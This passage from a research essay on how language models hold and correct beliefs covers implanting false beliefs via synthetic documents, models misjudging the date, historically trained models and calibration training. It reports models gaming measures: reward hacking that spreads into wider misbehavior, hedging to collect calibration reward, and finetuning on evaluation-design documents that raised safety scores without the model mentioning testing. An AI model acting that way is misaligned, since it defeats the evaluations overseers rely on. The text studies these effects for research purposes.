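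They then made the test stricter by implanting 20 false and 20 true claims in Llama 3.1 8B and training a probe to tell them apart. The probe identified most of the false claims, including ones on subjects it had not seen in training, but it missed all those about events after the cutoff and three of the five about earlier events. The network therefore often represented implanted falsehoods differently from truths, but this difference may have little to do with disbelief. The probe relied partly on features associated with how normal or surprising something is, and the synthetic documents used words of surprise unusually often.

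A belief can also pass the behavioral tests without replacing an older one. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable. Reward hacking means exploiting a flaw in a test to get a high score without doing the task. Models that learn to do this often start behaving badly in other ways, and the researchers hoped the new belief would prevent this wider misbehavior. The model came to approve of reward hacking, even in debate and under adversarial prompts.

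They then trained the model on programming problems that it could pass only by cheating. Afterward, it misbehaved more in other settings than models that had never read the documents. On a combined measure of misbehavior, the four runs with SDF scored 0.37 to 0.55, and five runs without it scored 0.25 to 0.36. In models without SDF, a training prompt that described the cheating as acceptable prevented the wider misbehavior.

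Jose and Stastny conclude that SDF can add a new association but struggles to override an old one. In support, they found that documents linking reward hacking to particular ethical views led models to adopt those views once the models had learned to cheat. They were trying to change a value judgment rather than a fact, so the result may not carry over to claims about baking or gravity. But it shows that a model can answer as if it firmly holds a belief while what it learned earlier still affects its behavior.

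### Why finetuning is an imperfect model of pretraining

SDF concentrates a falsehood far more than pretraining does. In SDF, half the documents concern a single claim. The same 20 million tokens would make up about 0.0003% of the 7.4 trillion used to train the OLMo models. SDF also comes after post-training, so the falsehoods it implants don't go through whatever corrections post-training makes to myths from pretraining.

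Because of this concentration, SDF models sometimes brought up the implanted subject when answering distantly related questions. In a small model, Slocum and colleagues found signs of the subject in the network's activity even when it was processing ordinary web pages. Adding web pages to the training data reduced these effects, as did the tag at the start of each document.

The traces can look like self-knowledge even though the models didn't seem to know that the implanted claim was false. Without the web pages and the tag, the claim's subject was prominent in the network, and models sometimes named it when the researchers asked what false information they had recently learned. But they named it about as often when asked what *true* information they had recently learned. With the web pages and the tag, they could hardly name it in a single reply. Asking about surprising beliefs worked better,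 probably because the documents had so often described the claim as surprising.

A bias from pretraining would be harder to find this way, because the model learned it along with everything else and no single subject stands out. But it should be easier to correct, because the 40,000 synthetic documents all supported the same claim, whereas the web contains many pages explaining that broken mirrors don't bring bad luck. A model that can't reject the claim in those documents might still reject a myth that its training text both repeated and refuted.

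## Models that misjudge the date, and models trained only on old text

Every model's training text ends before anyone uses the model, so a model that assumes its latest training text is current will always be wrong about the date. This error arises without anyone deliberately introducing it. A model could correct it without new facts by reasoning about how developers build and release models.

### Gemini 3 and the year 2025

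In November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had early access to Google's Gemini 3. By his account, it "refused to believe me that it is 2025" and kept inventing reasons why he must be tricking it. When he showed it articles and images from 2025, it replied that AI had generated them and pointed to tiny details in image thumbnails as proof. Karpathy then realized he had not turned on the search tool. Once he did, the model searched the web and accepted that he was right. It also apologized, according to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*.

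This was one conversation, and Karpathy suspected that his early version had an outdated system prompt, which might have misled the model about the date.

Other users published summaries of the model's reasoning. One, who writes an AI newsletter, asked Gemini 3 to edit an issue. The system prompt gave the correct date, November 18, 2025, but in its reasoning the model treated the newsletter as fiction set in 2025, and it returned its edits without mentioning this. In February 2026, another user asked who led the US Department of War. In its reasoning, the model described search results from 2026 as a sign of "alternate reality or satire". It still correctly named Pete Hegseth in its answer, so a test that scored only answers would have missed the problem.

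Users have reported similar errors in other versions. In *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a user reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the right date in the web app but kept giving May 2024 in AI Studio, a site for developers. Someone explained in a reply that the app has tools for looking up the date. In *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future*, a user complained that a coding agent had added dead links as references and had taken 2026 to be in the future.

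All of this evidence is anecdotal, and people post their strangest conversations, so the posts can't show how common the behavior was. Google's *Prompt design strategies*, a guide for developers, is better evidence that it was more than a few odd cases. The guide recommends prompting Gemini 3 Flash with "Remember it is 2026 this year" and telling it that its knowledge cutoff is January 2025. It gives no figures for how much this helps.

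### Why real evidence looked fake

Old training text explains why Gemini 3 initially assumed the year was 2024, but not why it held to that assumption so firmly. Every model is trained on old text, and most readily accept even false statements in a prompt.

The firmness might come from training. Developers train models on huge numbers of exercises, many with invented details, and a model could learn from them that surprising details are a sign of an exercise. The newsletter writer gave Gemini 3 an ordinary coding task and asked how likely it was that this was an evaluation, and the answers ranged from 10% to 65%. But the question itself may have raised the estimates, and outsiders can't inspect how Google trained the model.

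Google may instead have trained the model to resist manipulation, because attackers often try to make a model accept a false account of its situation. This explanation fits Karpathy's story well, because the model rejected articles he could have faked but accepted results from a search tool, which he could not easily have faked. It fits the other cases less well, because the model doubted search results too. Training on tests explains those cases better, though both kinds of training may have contributed.

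Suspecting that evidence is forged does little harm when the prior is reasonable. Suppose that Gemini 3 began with odds of 99 to 1 against the year being 2025, and allowed for forgery by treating Karpathy's articles as only 20-to-1 evidence for 2025. The odds would still have been about 5 to 1 against 2025. If it had started from even odds, the same evidence would have brought the odds to 20 to 1 in favor.

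### What a model could infer from its cutoff

A model that knows its cutoff can work out a much better prior. Developers need months to train and test a model after its data end, and people then use it for months or years. If they use it evenly over that period, the average gap between the cutoff and a conversation is

average gap = delay before release + half the period of use

Suppose the training text ends in December 2024, the developer releases the model at the start of November 2025, and people use it evenly for 18 months. (The figures are invented.) The average gap is then 10 + 9 = 19 months, and a conversation chosen at random falls in each year with these probabilities:

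| Year | Months of use | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | 0 | 0% |
| 2025 | 2 | 11% |
| 2026 | 12 | 67% |
| 2027 | 4 | 22% |

The last year in the data is the only year in the table that can't be right. A model that had made this calculation wouldn't treat a prompt dated November 2025 as unusual. It could make the calculation without exact figures, because its training text describes when developers released earlier models and when those models' training data ended.

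The calculation requires the model's estimate of its own cutoff to be correct, and models often place it too early. *LLMLagBench* (2025) compares the cutoffs that developers announce, the cutoffs that models give, and its own estimates, which it makes by looking for sudden changes in a model's knowledge of events over time. Where it found two such changes, the table gives the later one.

| Model | Developer's date | Model's own answer | Measured |
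| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3 Opus | August 2023 | 2021 | August 2023 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | April 2024 | September 2022 | March 2024 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | December 2024 |
| DeepSeek V3 (March 2025 version) | None given | September 2023 | July 2024 |

Not every model makes this mistake. Cohere's Command A named June 2024, two months later than the benchmark's estimate.

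One likely reason for the early answers is that people keep writing about a month for years afterward. The last months before a cutoff therefore take up little of the training text, and a model that judges by the amount of text will place its cutoff too early. If so, this is a frequency bias that a model could correct without any information about recent events. It should move its estimate of its cutoff later, and its estimate of the current date later still.

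### Measuring the year a model assumes

Some evidence suggests that ordinary post-training does not produce this inference. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) asked OLMo 2 models for the current year with ten different prompts. Before post-training, the 1-billion-parameter version's answers averaged 2011 and varied widely. After finetuning on example conversations, it always answered 2023. Its pretraining data ended in December 2023, so nobody could have used the model in that year.

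The researchers then repeated the finetuning with altered conversations. When they added a fixed number to every year, the model's answer moved by almost exactly that number. When they removed every conversation containing a number of 1000 or more, the model answered 2021. So the model's answer depended heavily on which years the conversations mentioned and did not account for the time between training and use.

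They also measured the current year implied by a model's verb tenses. A model should predict "was" after "In 1960 there" and "will" after the same phrase with a future year. The implied current year is the first year for which present and future verbs are more probable than past ones. Across 13 models without post-training, it differed from the cutoff by an average of 0.85 years. In OLMo 2, it also closely matched the year implied by counting years and verb tenses in the training text.

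Stating the year in the system prompt changed what models said much more than it changed their grammar. van Adrichem and colleagues tried 351 years between 1900 and 2250:

| Model | Names the stated year | Uses verb tenses that fit it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo 2 1B, finetuned with a year in its system prompt | 94.6% | 1.7% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 100% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 100% | 53.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.6% | 25.6% |

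A model may therefore confirm that it is 2041 and still write about 2035 in the future tense. The grammar test is demanding, however, because a fragment such as "In 2035 there" could come from a document written in any year, and many of the stated years were absurd. The largest model had 27 billion parameters, so these results don't show how the strongest current assistants behave, especially when they can reason before answering.

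A date in the system prompt can affect answers that have nothing to do with dates. *The Date You Didn't Set* (Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh, 2026) tested six open models on mathematics, programming, general knowledge and following instructions. Switching between two dates between 2024 and 2026 changed whether the answer was correct on a median of 6.6% of questions. Little of this effect looks like reasoning about time. Moving the date by one day changed correctness on 4.3% of questions, about as much as changing how many questions the computer processed at once. The dates 1970 and 2000 had no more effect than random recent ones, even though no model could be running before its own training cutoff.

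Two Llama models reacted strongly to some dates far from the cutoff stated in their prompts. Zahran and colleagues searched for the dates that changed the models' output most, and a date in 1963 lowered Llama 3.2 3B's instruction-following score by 20.8 percentage points. Most of the Llama models' losses came from refusing to answer. Even if the models were reacting to the mismatch between date and cutoff, they should have answered, because the date was irrelevant to the tasks.

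### Models with a cutoff a century ago

Modern assistants can repeat remarks about their own limits that they learned in training, but a model trained only on old books has read nothing about language models or knowledge cutoffs. If it warned that its information might be out of date, that would be stronger evidence that it had inferred this itself. Researchers have built several such models, mainly to study history and forecasting.

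In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM, a 7.24-billion-parameter model, on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes Talkie-1930, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of mostly English text from before 1931. In *Lüshi-1840*, Liu (2026) trained a 983-million-parameter model on 12,262 classical Chinese books that he selected as written before 1840.

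The builders have to check that no later text slipped in. One method measures how improbable a model finds a description of a dated event:

surprisal = −log₂ P(description) / length in bytes

If a model was trained only on text from before a cutoff date, its surprisal should rise for events after that date. Luo and colleagues tested this with 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines. Surprisal rose around the cutoff in TypewriterLM and Talkie but stayed flat in Llama 3.1 8B, a modern model.

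They also asked the models directly about 1,744 of the events. An answer counted as correct if it gave the right year and an accurate detail not in the question.

| Model | Correct, events before the cutoff | Correct, events after the cutoff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TypewriterLM, larger instruction set | 6.2% | 0.1% |
| Talkie-1930, post-trained | 34.5% | 0.0% |

The right-hand column is weaker evidence against leakage than it appears, because a model that recalls so little of what it should could also fail to recall text that had leaked in. Some text did leak into TypewriterLM's training data, and the model recalled the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced both to journals whose records used the date of the first volume. Levine and colleagues report that Talkie can give some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany.

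Chinese books were harder to date. Liu first assigned each book to the first dynasty named in its opening lines. This put the collected works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, in the Liang dynasty of the sixth century. A language model then sorted most of the books by title, category and opening characters, and further rules removed later passages, though some remained. Liu tested the new model on court annals compiled between 1914 and 1927, dividing the model's surprisal by that of a modern model. This ratio was 1.38 times as high for events after 1840 as for events up to 1820. The same comparison gave about 1.00 in four modern models.

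The ratio had been climbing since the 1770s, so it did not jump sharply at 1840. Liu also compared two smaller models, one trained with later court records and one without, and their results diverged from the 1820s onward. The court chronicles in Lüshi-1840's training text stop at 1820, because officials did not compile the next reign's chronicles until 1856. The training text therefore included books from the 1830s but few accounts of what happened in that decade. Modern models may place their cutoffs too early for the same reason.

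### Do historical models know that their picture is dated?

None of these three projects tested this. Surprisal is a poor substitute, because a model can assign low probability to a sentence that is false, fictional, or about something that happened after the cutoff. Gemini 3 seems to have confused fiction with events after its cutoff.

In one example, Liu gave Lüshi-1840 the beginning of a definition of "fire-wheel carriage", a mid-nineteenth-century term for a train. The model continued, "so named because it has the force of fire", without signaling that the term was new to it. This is weak evidence, since a model without post-training continues a definition as a book would. Liu notes that such a model can't report its own cutoff, and that asking for it would confuse the model's knowledge with its ability to follow instructions.

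Post-training solves that problem but can introduce modern ideas. Levine and colleagues used Claude models to grade Talkie's answers and to hold conversations for it to learn from, so any acknowledgment in Talkie's output that its knowledge is limited might come from Claude. TypewriterLM is a better test subject because the example replies it was trained on contain only words from the old documents they were based on, plus a short list of function words. Researchers could give it a newspaper from 1950 and see whether its replies treat the paper as a hoax or as evidence that time has passed.

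The text used to train a historical model is an incomplete record of its period. Books from Harvard's library supply 97.7% of TypewriterLM's training text, most of it from the nineteenth century. People who couldn't write, or whose letters nobody kept, hardly appear. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) warn that talking to such a model does not establish what people of the period believed, because archives depend on what people wrote and what others preserved. Talking to one can still change users' views of the past, whether or not it represents the past accurately. In their experiment with 240 people, those who interacted with Talkie became less inclined to think that people in the past were more moral, compared with those who used GPT-5.5.

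Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a much harder test, in which a model trained only on text up to 1911 would have to discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. The model would have to use evidence from the physics books in its training text to reject Newton's theory of gravity, which almost all of those books treated as correct. Success would show that a model can reject a claim its training text repeats almost without exception. But the model might do this by weighing the physics alone, without considering why it had accepted Newton's theory. It could also appear to succeed because text written after 1911 had leaked into its training data, and a single later physics textbook might be enough.

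## Training models to discount what they learned by repetition

A model trained only on text from before 1911 would have to reject Newton's theory without help. Developers could instead train a model to discount what it has merely read often. This training might aim to remove one known bias, improve how the model updates its beliefs on any subject, or teach it to examine how it acquired a belief. Only the third is meta-level doubt, but better updating would also help, because a model that weighs evidence properly can recover from a bad prior.

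Removing a known bias is the easiest of these aims, and researchers have achieved it. Finetuning nearly eliminated Llama 3 8B's errors on ciphers and removed most of the effect of a repeated table on Gemma 3 4B. In both cases the researchers had already identified the bias and built the training examples around it, so the model didn't have to identify it.

### Imitating an ideal reasoner

Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tried to improve how models update in general. They had models recommend flights to a simulated user. In each of five rounds, the model saw three flights that differed in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. It recommended one and then learned which the user preferred. The user's tastes stayed fixed, and the model had to infer them from these choices.

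There were just 624 possible users, so a simple program could solve the problem exactly. It first treated all users as equally likely, then used Bayes' rule after each round to shift probability toward those who would have made that round's choice.

The researchers finetuned three open models on conversations in which this program made the recommendations. For comparison, they finetuned the same models on conversations in which an "oracle" always recommended the flight the user wanted. The table gives the percentage of correct recommendations after the first and fifth rounds. Guessing would give 33%.

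| Model | No finetuning | Taught by the oracle | Taught by the Bayesian program |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 9B | 37 → 37 | 50 → 61 | 57 → 76 |
| Llama 3 8B | 36 → 38 | 48 → 62 | 57 → 75 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 37 → 37 | 43 → 53 | 55 → 68 |

The program itself went from 58% to 81%. It was often wrong in the early rounds, yet it was a better teacher than the oracle. This is probably because its recommendations reflect the evidence so far, while the oracle's depend on facts that nobody could infer from the conversation. Random mistakes did not have the same benefit, as Gemma reached only 45% when the researchers made the oracle recommend a wrong flight 40% of the time.

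The gains carried over to other tasks without further training. After five rounds, the models taught by the program recommended the right hotel 59% to 66% of the time, compared with 36% to 41% for the original models. With real products from an online shop, they scored 69% to 73%, compared with 43% to 59%. The shopping result is more impressive because the range of possible tastes is too large for anyone to easily write an exact Bayesian program. But all these tasks involve inferring what somebody likes from a series of choices.

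In one analysis, before finetuning, Gemma did worse with users whose tastes were further from its prior about what people like. After Bayesian teaching, it no longer did worse with these users.

Losing a prior can also hurt performance. When 500 people replaced the simulated users, the original models did well from the start, apparently because they assumed that most people like cheap flights. They did not improve over the rounds, while the models taught by the program did and, in at least some model families, overtook them. The program's uniform prior suited the simulated users, whose tastes were equally common, better than it suited real people.

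Some of the improvement may have come from finetuning teaching Gemma to turn known tastes into a recommendation, rather than to update. The original Gemma recommended the right flight only 38% of the time even when the researchers gave it the program's estimate of a user's tastes.

In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) separated these two skills in the finetuned Gemma models. They trained probes to read each model's beliefs about the user from its internal activity, then had the exact program make recommendations from those beliefs.

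| Gemma taught by | Model's own agreement with the ideal choice | Agreement when the program uses the model's beliefs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The Bayesian program | 84% | 86% |
| The oracle | 69% | 78% |

The model taught by the program had better beliefs and acted on nearly everything the probes could read, while the model taught by the oracle had useful information that it did not act on. Tsvilodub and colleagues also inserted artificial beliefs into the networks and checked whether the recommendations changed when they should and otherwise stayed the same. The model taught by the program scored 77% and the other model 52% (chance is 50%).

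Bayesian teaching improved belief updating, at least about people's preferences, but it did not require Gemma to examine the source of its initial assumptions about which flights people like.

### Seeking evidence against a guess

A model that collects only evidence that fits its guess gains little from good updating. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured this tendency with a game that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. The player sees three numbers, such as 2-4-6, that fit a hidden rule. To find the rule, the player proposes other triples and learns whether each one fits.

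Suppose a player guesses that each number is two more than the last, but the rule is any increasing sequence. Testing 10-12-14 gets a yes under either rule, so the player learns nothing. Testing 1-5-20 also gets a yes, which proves the guess wrong. The researchers measure confirmation bias with the ratio

I:C = tests that contradict the current guess / tests that fit the current guess

A low ratio indicates more confirmation bias. But a test that fits the guess can also refute it if the hidden rule is narrower. If the rule were even numbers rising by two, 3-5-7 would fit the player's guess but get a no. Jhaveri and colleagues accept this objection but point out that their hidden rules were generally broad.

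In all eleven setups tested, counting a model with and without extended reasoning as two, models ran more tests that fitted their guess than tests that contradicted it. Models with a higher ratio of contradicting to fitting tests usually found more rules. But reasoning raised Qwen3-32B's success rate from 33% to 41% while its ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14, so a model can improve at the game while showing more confirmation bias by this measure.

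Two prompts borrowed from research on people raised average success across the six reasoning setups from 42% to 56%. One, called Think-in-Opposites, told the model to pick a property of the last triple and propose a triple with the opposite property. The other told it to look for two complementary rules at once.

The researchers then tried to get the same behavior without the Think-in-Opposites prompt by finetuning models on tests that Qwen3 models had proposed with it. The 72,000 examples covered only the choice of tests, because the aim was to teach exploration, and included games that the prompted models had lost. After finetuning, the models did about as well without the prompt as they had with it. An 8-billion-parameter model nearly tripled its success rate after training on tests from a 32-billion-parameter model.

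Some of this carried over to a different game, in which the player works out which objects turn on a machine and by what rule. The finetuned models did better than the originals, but giving the originals a version of the prompt written for that game helped more than finetuning did.

The researchers also gave the models competition mathematics problems, told them whenever an answer was wrong, and allowed up to five retries. After finetuning, the 8-billion-parameter model eventually solved 60% of one set, up from 33%, and 40% of another, up from 30%. The larger model's gains, from 73% to 80% and from 52% to 54%, could be due to chance.

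This training improved how the models gathered evidence, which is part of updating. A model can propose an opposite triple without identifying why it made its first guess. In this game the reason hardly matters, because a test can show whether the guess is right.

### Training a model to agree with its later answers

Another approach uses only the model's own answers. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked models to answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, with all the earlier answers in view. The probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. A rational reasoner's beliefs should not drift predictably like this, according to the martingale property, which also underlies the Martingale Score.

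The researchers finetuned the models to start where they would otherwise end up. Their self-consistency loss compares the probabilities at an earlier position in the series with those at a later one:

loss = −Σ p_later(a) × ln p_earlier(a)

The sum runs over the possible answers *a*, and training treats the later probabilities as a fixed target. The loss is lowest when the earlier probabilities equal the later ones. Kim and colleagues prove that if training brings the KL divergence between the two distributions down to a small ε, the remaining predictable drift is at most a constant times √ε. In practice, drift fell substantially on the question set they trained on and on two others.

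This loss does not include the correct answer. If a model assigns a popular myth 90% probability throughout the series, there is no drift to remove. If it starts at 60% and drifts up to 90%, training pushes the first answer toward 90% as well. Kim and colleagues describe the martingale property as necessary but not sufficient for valid Bayesian inference, and state that their method stabilizes beliefs whether or not they are correct.

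Its effect on calibration was mixed. The table gives Llama 3.1 8B's expected calibration error, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy, so lower is better. In the last two columns, the prompt also included five answers the model had given independently to the same question.

| Question set | Ordinary question | Five answers in the prompt | Five answers and finetuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
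| CommonsenseQA (used in training) | 0.107 | 0.197 | 0.067 |
| AI2-ARC | 0.125 | 0.126 | 0.085 |
| TinyMMLU | 0.246 | 0.128 | 0.157 |

With the same prompt, finetuning improved calibration on two sets and worsened it on the third, while accuracy changed by no more than about a point. The method therefore removes one inconsistency from a model's updating, but the model could still keep all its popular falsehoods.

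### Rewarding honest confidence

To make a model less sure of popular falsehoods, the training signal has to include the truth. A calibration reward does this by scoring the model's stated confidence against the right answer. Let *c* be the confidence and *x* be 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. One such reward, based on the Brier score, is

reward = 1 − (c − x)²

If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, the expected reward is

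1 − p(1 − c)² − (1 − p)c²

This is highest at c = p, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. A model that is usually wrong when it repeats familiar sayings would do better by being less confident in them.

The model could also gain by hedging. Suppose the training set has 100 questions. The model's answers to 50 of them are right and well founded, and its answers to the other 50 are popular errors.

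| Stated confidence | Reward on right answers | Reward on popular errors | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% on everything | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 50% on everything | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 100% on right answers, 0% on errors | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

A model that states 50% confidence in every answer gets half of the possible improvement without identifying any errors. It also counts as perfectly calibrated, because half of its answers are right. But if the mix of questions changes and 95 of the next 100 answers are right, it will still state 50%, while a model that can recognize its errors will need no adjustment.

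More training on the same reward should favor a model that can recognize its errors, because that model scores higher. But a model may also score higher by memorizing which sayings are false. And if the people or models that wrote the answer key included the same falsehoods, training the model to match it would make the model more confident in them.

### Good corrections and bad ones

A model that learns to doubt its own answers may become too easy to talk out of them. In the mathematics test that Jhaveri and colleagues used, models were told that an answer was wrong only when it was, so a model that abandoned its answer at any objection would not have been penalized.

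Suppose instead that a model gets 80 of 100 questions right, and that a critic objects to all 20 wrong answers and to 40 of the right ones. The model keeps its 80 right answers if it never yields, but ends with only 60 if it always yields, even if it corrects all 20 wrong ones. Training only on justified objections would reward always yielding, which does worse here. Gemma 3 12B already gave too much weight to disagreement in the experiments with hidden answers, and such training could make that worse.

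Balanced training would mix justified objections with unjustified ones and reward the model for telling them apart. To do that, a model needs some evidence about the objection, such as the quality of the argument or the critic's record. The critic's stated accuracy is the simplest kind, and models can misuse even that. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) gave Gemma and Qwen models multiple-choice questions with four options, along with the prediction of an adviser who was right with probability *r* and otherwise picked one of the three wrong options at random. Compared with any other option, the adviser's choice should gain a factor of

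r / ((1 − r)/3) = 3r / (1 − r)

At 25% accuracy, this factor is 1, so the model should ignore the advice. At 0%, it is 0, so the model should rule out the option the adviser names. Both models instead moved substantially toward the adviser's choice in both cases.

Using Bayesian teaching, a model could learn to imitate a program that calculates the right response to advisers of many different accuracies. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) describes another method, Epistemic Context Learning, in which models calibrate their trust in other agents from the history of their interactions. These methods would help a model judge a critic in the prompt, but not the websites it read in pretraining.

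### Labeling text by source and date

A model can identify where a belief came from only if training preserved information about the source. One way to preserve it is to label the pretraining text. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* put the web domain, such as en.wikipedia.org, before each document for the first 90% of training. The final 10% used unlabeled text, because a model trained only on labeled documents did badly without labels, averaging 50.3% on ten tests compared with 55.7% for a normally trained model. With this final stage, a 1.6-billion-parameter model matched a normally trained one that used 50% more data.

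The labels also gave users some control over the model's answers. Putting a trivia site's web address before a question raised accuracy on a commonsense test from 54.7% to 60.9%. Using the address of 4chan, a message board known for offensive content, lowered it to 53.6%. The model had learned to write differently for different sources, but the user had to choose the source, and the model did not report which source an answer had come from.

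*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* replaced each domain name with a random string, and the model did equally well. So the gain in efficiency didn't depend on recognizable names, and seems to come from grouping documents. The model may still have learned which groups were reliable, since models in smaller experiments have learned the reliability of random tags.

Labels can also hurt performance. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) trained models on artificial languages and found that those trained with labels were worse at inferring a text's hidden characteristics from short prompts, but caught up when the prompts were longer. A model that always receives the source during training may not learn to infer it, which matters because users' questions usually come without labels.

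Date labels could help with outdated text, because a model that had stored a claim as a fact about 2010 could give it less weight now. Zhao and Zhu (2026) studied when a model learns to use such labels in *Specialists Learn Faster*. They invented 25,000 people whose jobs and other details changed between 2000 and 2024, and trained small models on yearly biographies, either in chronological order or shuffled.

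Their analysis measures the value of the year by how much using it can lower the training loss. This reduction equals the mutual information between the year and the fact, given the person. Suppose half the records say a person worked for one company and the other half name another. In shuffled text, a model that ignores the year does best by giving each company a probability of 50%, for a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. Using the year can reduce this loss to 0. In chronological text, neighboring records nearly always name the same company, so the year adds almost nothing.

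Accordingly, the models trained on shuffled text answered questions about any year reasonably well, while those trained in chronological order knew mainly the period they had read about last. The chronologically trained models needed 27% to 58% fewer training steps to learn a new fact, but this means only that they are easier to overwrite, and they would presumably learn a false fact just as readily. A label therefore does not guarantee that a model will connect a claim with its origin, because the label has to help predict the text.

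A developer can also build dates into the model's structure. *TiMoE* (2025) trains separate parts of a model on text from different periods and uses only the parts whose text is no later than the date of the question. Because the developer's rule selects the parts, the model need not judge whether its information is current.

Labels placed after a document are closer to what meta-level doubt requires. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* cites Khalifa and colleagues (2024), who added identifiers after documents to trace a model's knowledge to its training data. A model that could name the document behind a belief would still have to judge that document and act on the judgment. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* describes Learn2Discern, a benchmark that separates misjudging a source from failing to use a correct judgment. The models with implanted beliefs failed in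 the second way, since they could recognize the synthetic documents as untrustworthy but still treated most of their claims as true.

### A general skill or a second prior?

Supporters of training can argue that general doubt is learnable because models have already applied related skills beyond the tasks they were trained on. Models that learned to update their beliefs by training on flight recommendations also did so in shopping, where their teacher could not have been used. Models that learned to test guesses about numbers got better at working out the rule a machine follows. With enough varied examples, a model might likewise learn to consider where its beliefs came from.

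A skeptic would answer that finetuning replaces one prior with another. After finetuning on counting, for example, Llama 3 8B may only have learned to assign round numbers a lower probability. A model trained on popular misconceptions may learn to rate familiar claims as unlikely, including the true claim that the Earth orbits the Sun. And a model rewarded for modest confidence may simply learn to hedge.

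Qiu and colleagues ran an experiment that helps decide between these views. They taught Gemma with three versions of the Bayesian program, each starting with different assumptions about users.

| Teacher's starting assumptions | After round 1 | After round 5 | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All users equally likely | 57% | 76% | 19 points |
| Gemma's own assumptions | 51% | 71% | 20 points |
| The opposite of Gemma's assumptions | 50% | 66% | 16 points |
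| No teacher | 37% | 37% | 0 points |

All three models improved by a similar amount as they saw more of the user's choices. They should not have improved this way if training had only installed a new prior, so they had learned to respond to evidence. But the teacher's assumptions also affected the results, with the best and worst models 10 points apart by the last round, so training apparently passed on some of the teacher's prior too.

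The mathematics retries are harder to interpret. The smaller model may have become better at looking for alternatives, or more willing to accept feedback that it was wrong, which was always accurate. The game with the machine is better evidence of a general skill, because the models had to choose informative tests and were never told whether their guesses were right.

Hedging does not fully explain the results of Kim and colleagues either. Lowering confidence uniformly should hardly change how well a model's probabilities rank right answers above wrong ones. On a standard measure of this ranking, the finetuned Llama with five answers in its prompt beat the ordinary model on all three question sets. On CommonsenseQA, for example, it scored 94.2 and the ordinary model scored 91.9. Part of that gain came from the answers in the prompt, since the model without the finetuning scored 92.7 with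 the same kind of prompt.

In the flight, number and machine tasks, the evidence that corrected the model came during the conversation, as a user's choice or a yes or no. To doubt a belief because it was learned by repetition, a model has to lower its confidence before any such evidence arrives. This is where general doubt matters most and where the case for it is weakest. The models' success at responding to evidence makes such doubt more plausible, but doubting in advance is a different skill, and the training gave them no practice at it.

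A developer could train a model to discount repetition by implanting many claims in it, some through copies of one unreliable source and others through independent, reliable sources, and rewarding lower confidence only in the copied claims. The model might learn to weigh how it acquired each claim. Or it might learn another prior, such as distrusting any text that shares a quirk of style with the copied documents.

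## How to verify that a model has learned to doubt its prior

Suppose a developer trained a model in this way, and the model became less confident in claims it had learned from copies of one source. That would look like meta-level doubt, but a model could produce the same result in at least five other ways.

| Rival explanation | How the model could pass a weak test | What would expose it |
| --- | --- | --- |
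| It repeats text about bias | It remarks that web text over-reports plane crashes | Scoring its answers and ignoring its remarks |
| It obeys a hint | It changes any answer after a warning | Giving no warning |
| It hedges on everything | It lowers its confidence in every claim | Including well-founded claims |
| It trusts whatever the prompt says | It adopts a document's answer | Supplying no document |
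| It has learned the tested bias by name | It recalls a list of famous myths | Planting a new bias |

A model that has read about tests of doubt might do better on them without leaving any trace of this in what it writes. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which finetuning on synthetic documents about the design of evaluations made models score as safer on safety benchmarks, although they never mentioned being tested.

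### A proposed test

Researchers could exclude all five explanations with the following design. It is a proposal, and nobody appears to have run it.

The experimenter first invents a world of people, towns and diseases and writes down the facts about it. Invented facts are necessary because, as *The Future of Facts* (2026) notes, it is hard to estimate how common a real fact is in a modern training corpus, even with full access to the data. She then writes sources that report these facts with known accuracy and known skews. For example, many sites may copy one careless source, outdated reports may outnumber newer ones, or writers may over-report dramatic events. She can control the size of a skew as *Layer of Truth* (2025) did, by training models further on text in which a chosen share of the statements, such as 10%, 50% or 90%, give the false version.

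The experimenter then trains the model on these sources, mixed with plenty of ordinary text. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that this mixing also weakens the traces that planted claims leave in a network. A model might use any remaining traces to pick out planted claims without considering their sources, so the experimenter has to plant the true claims in the same way as the false ones.

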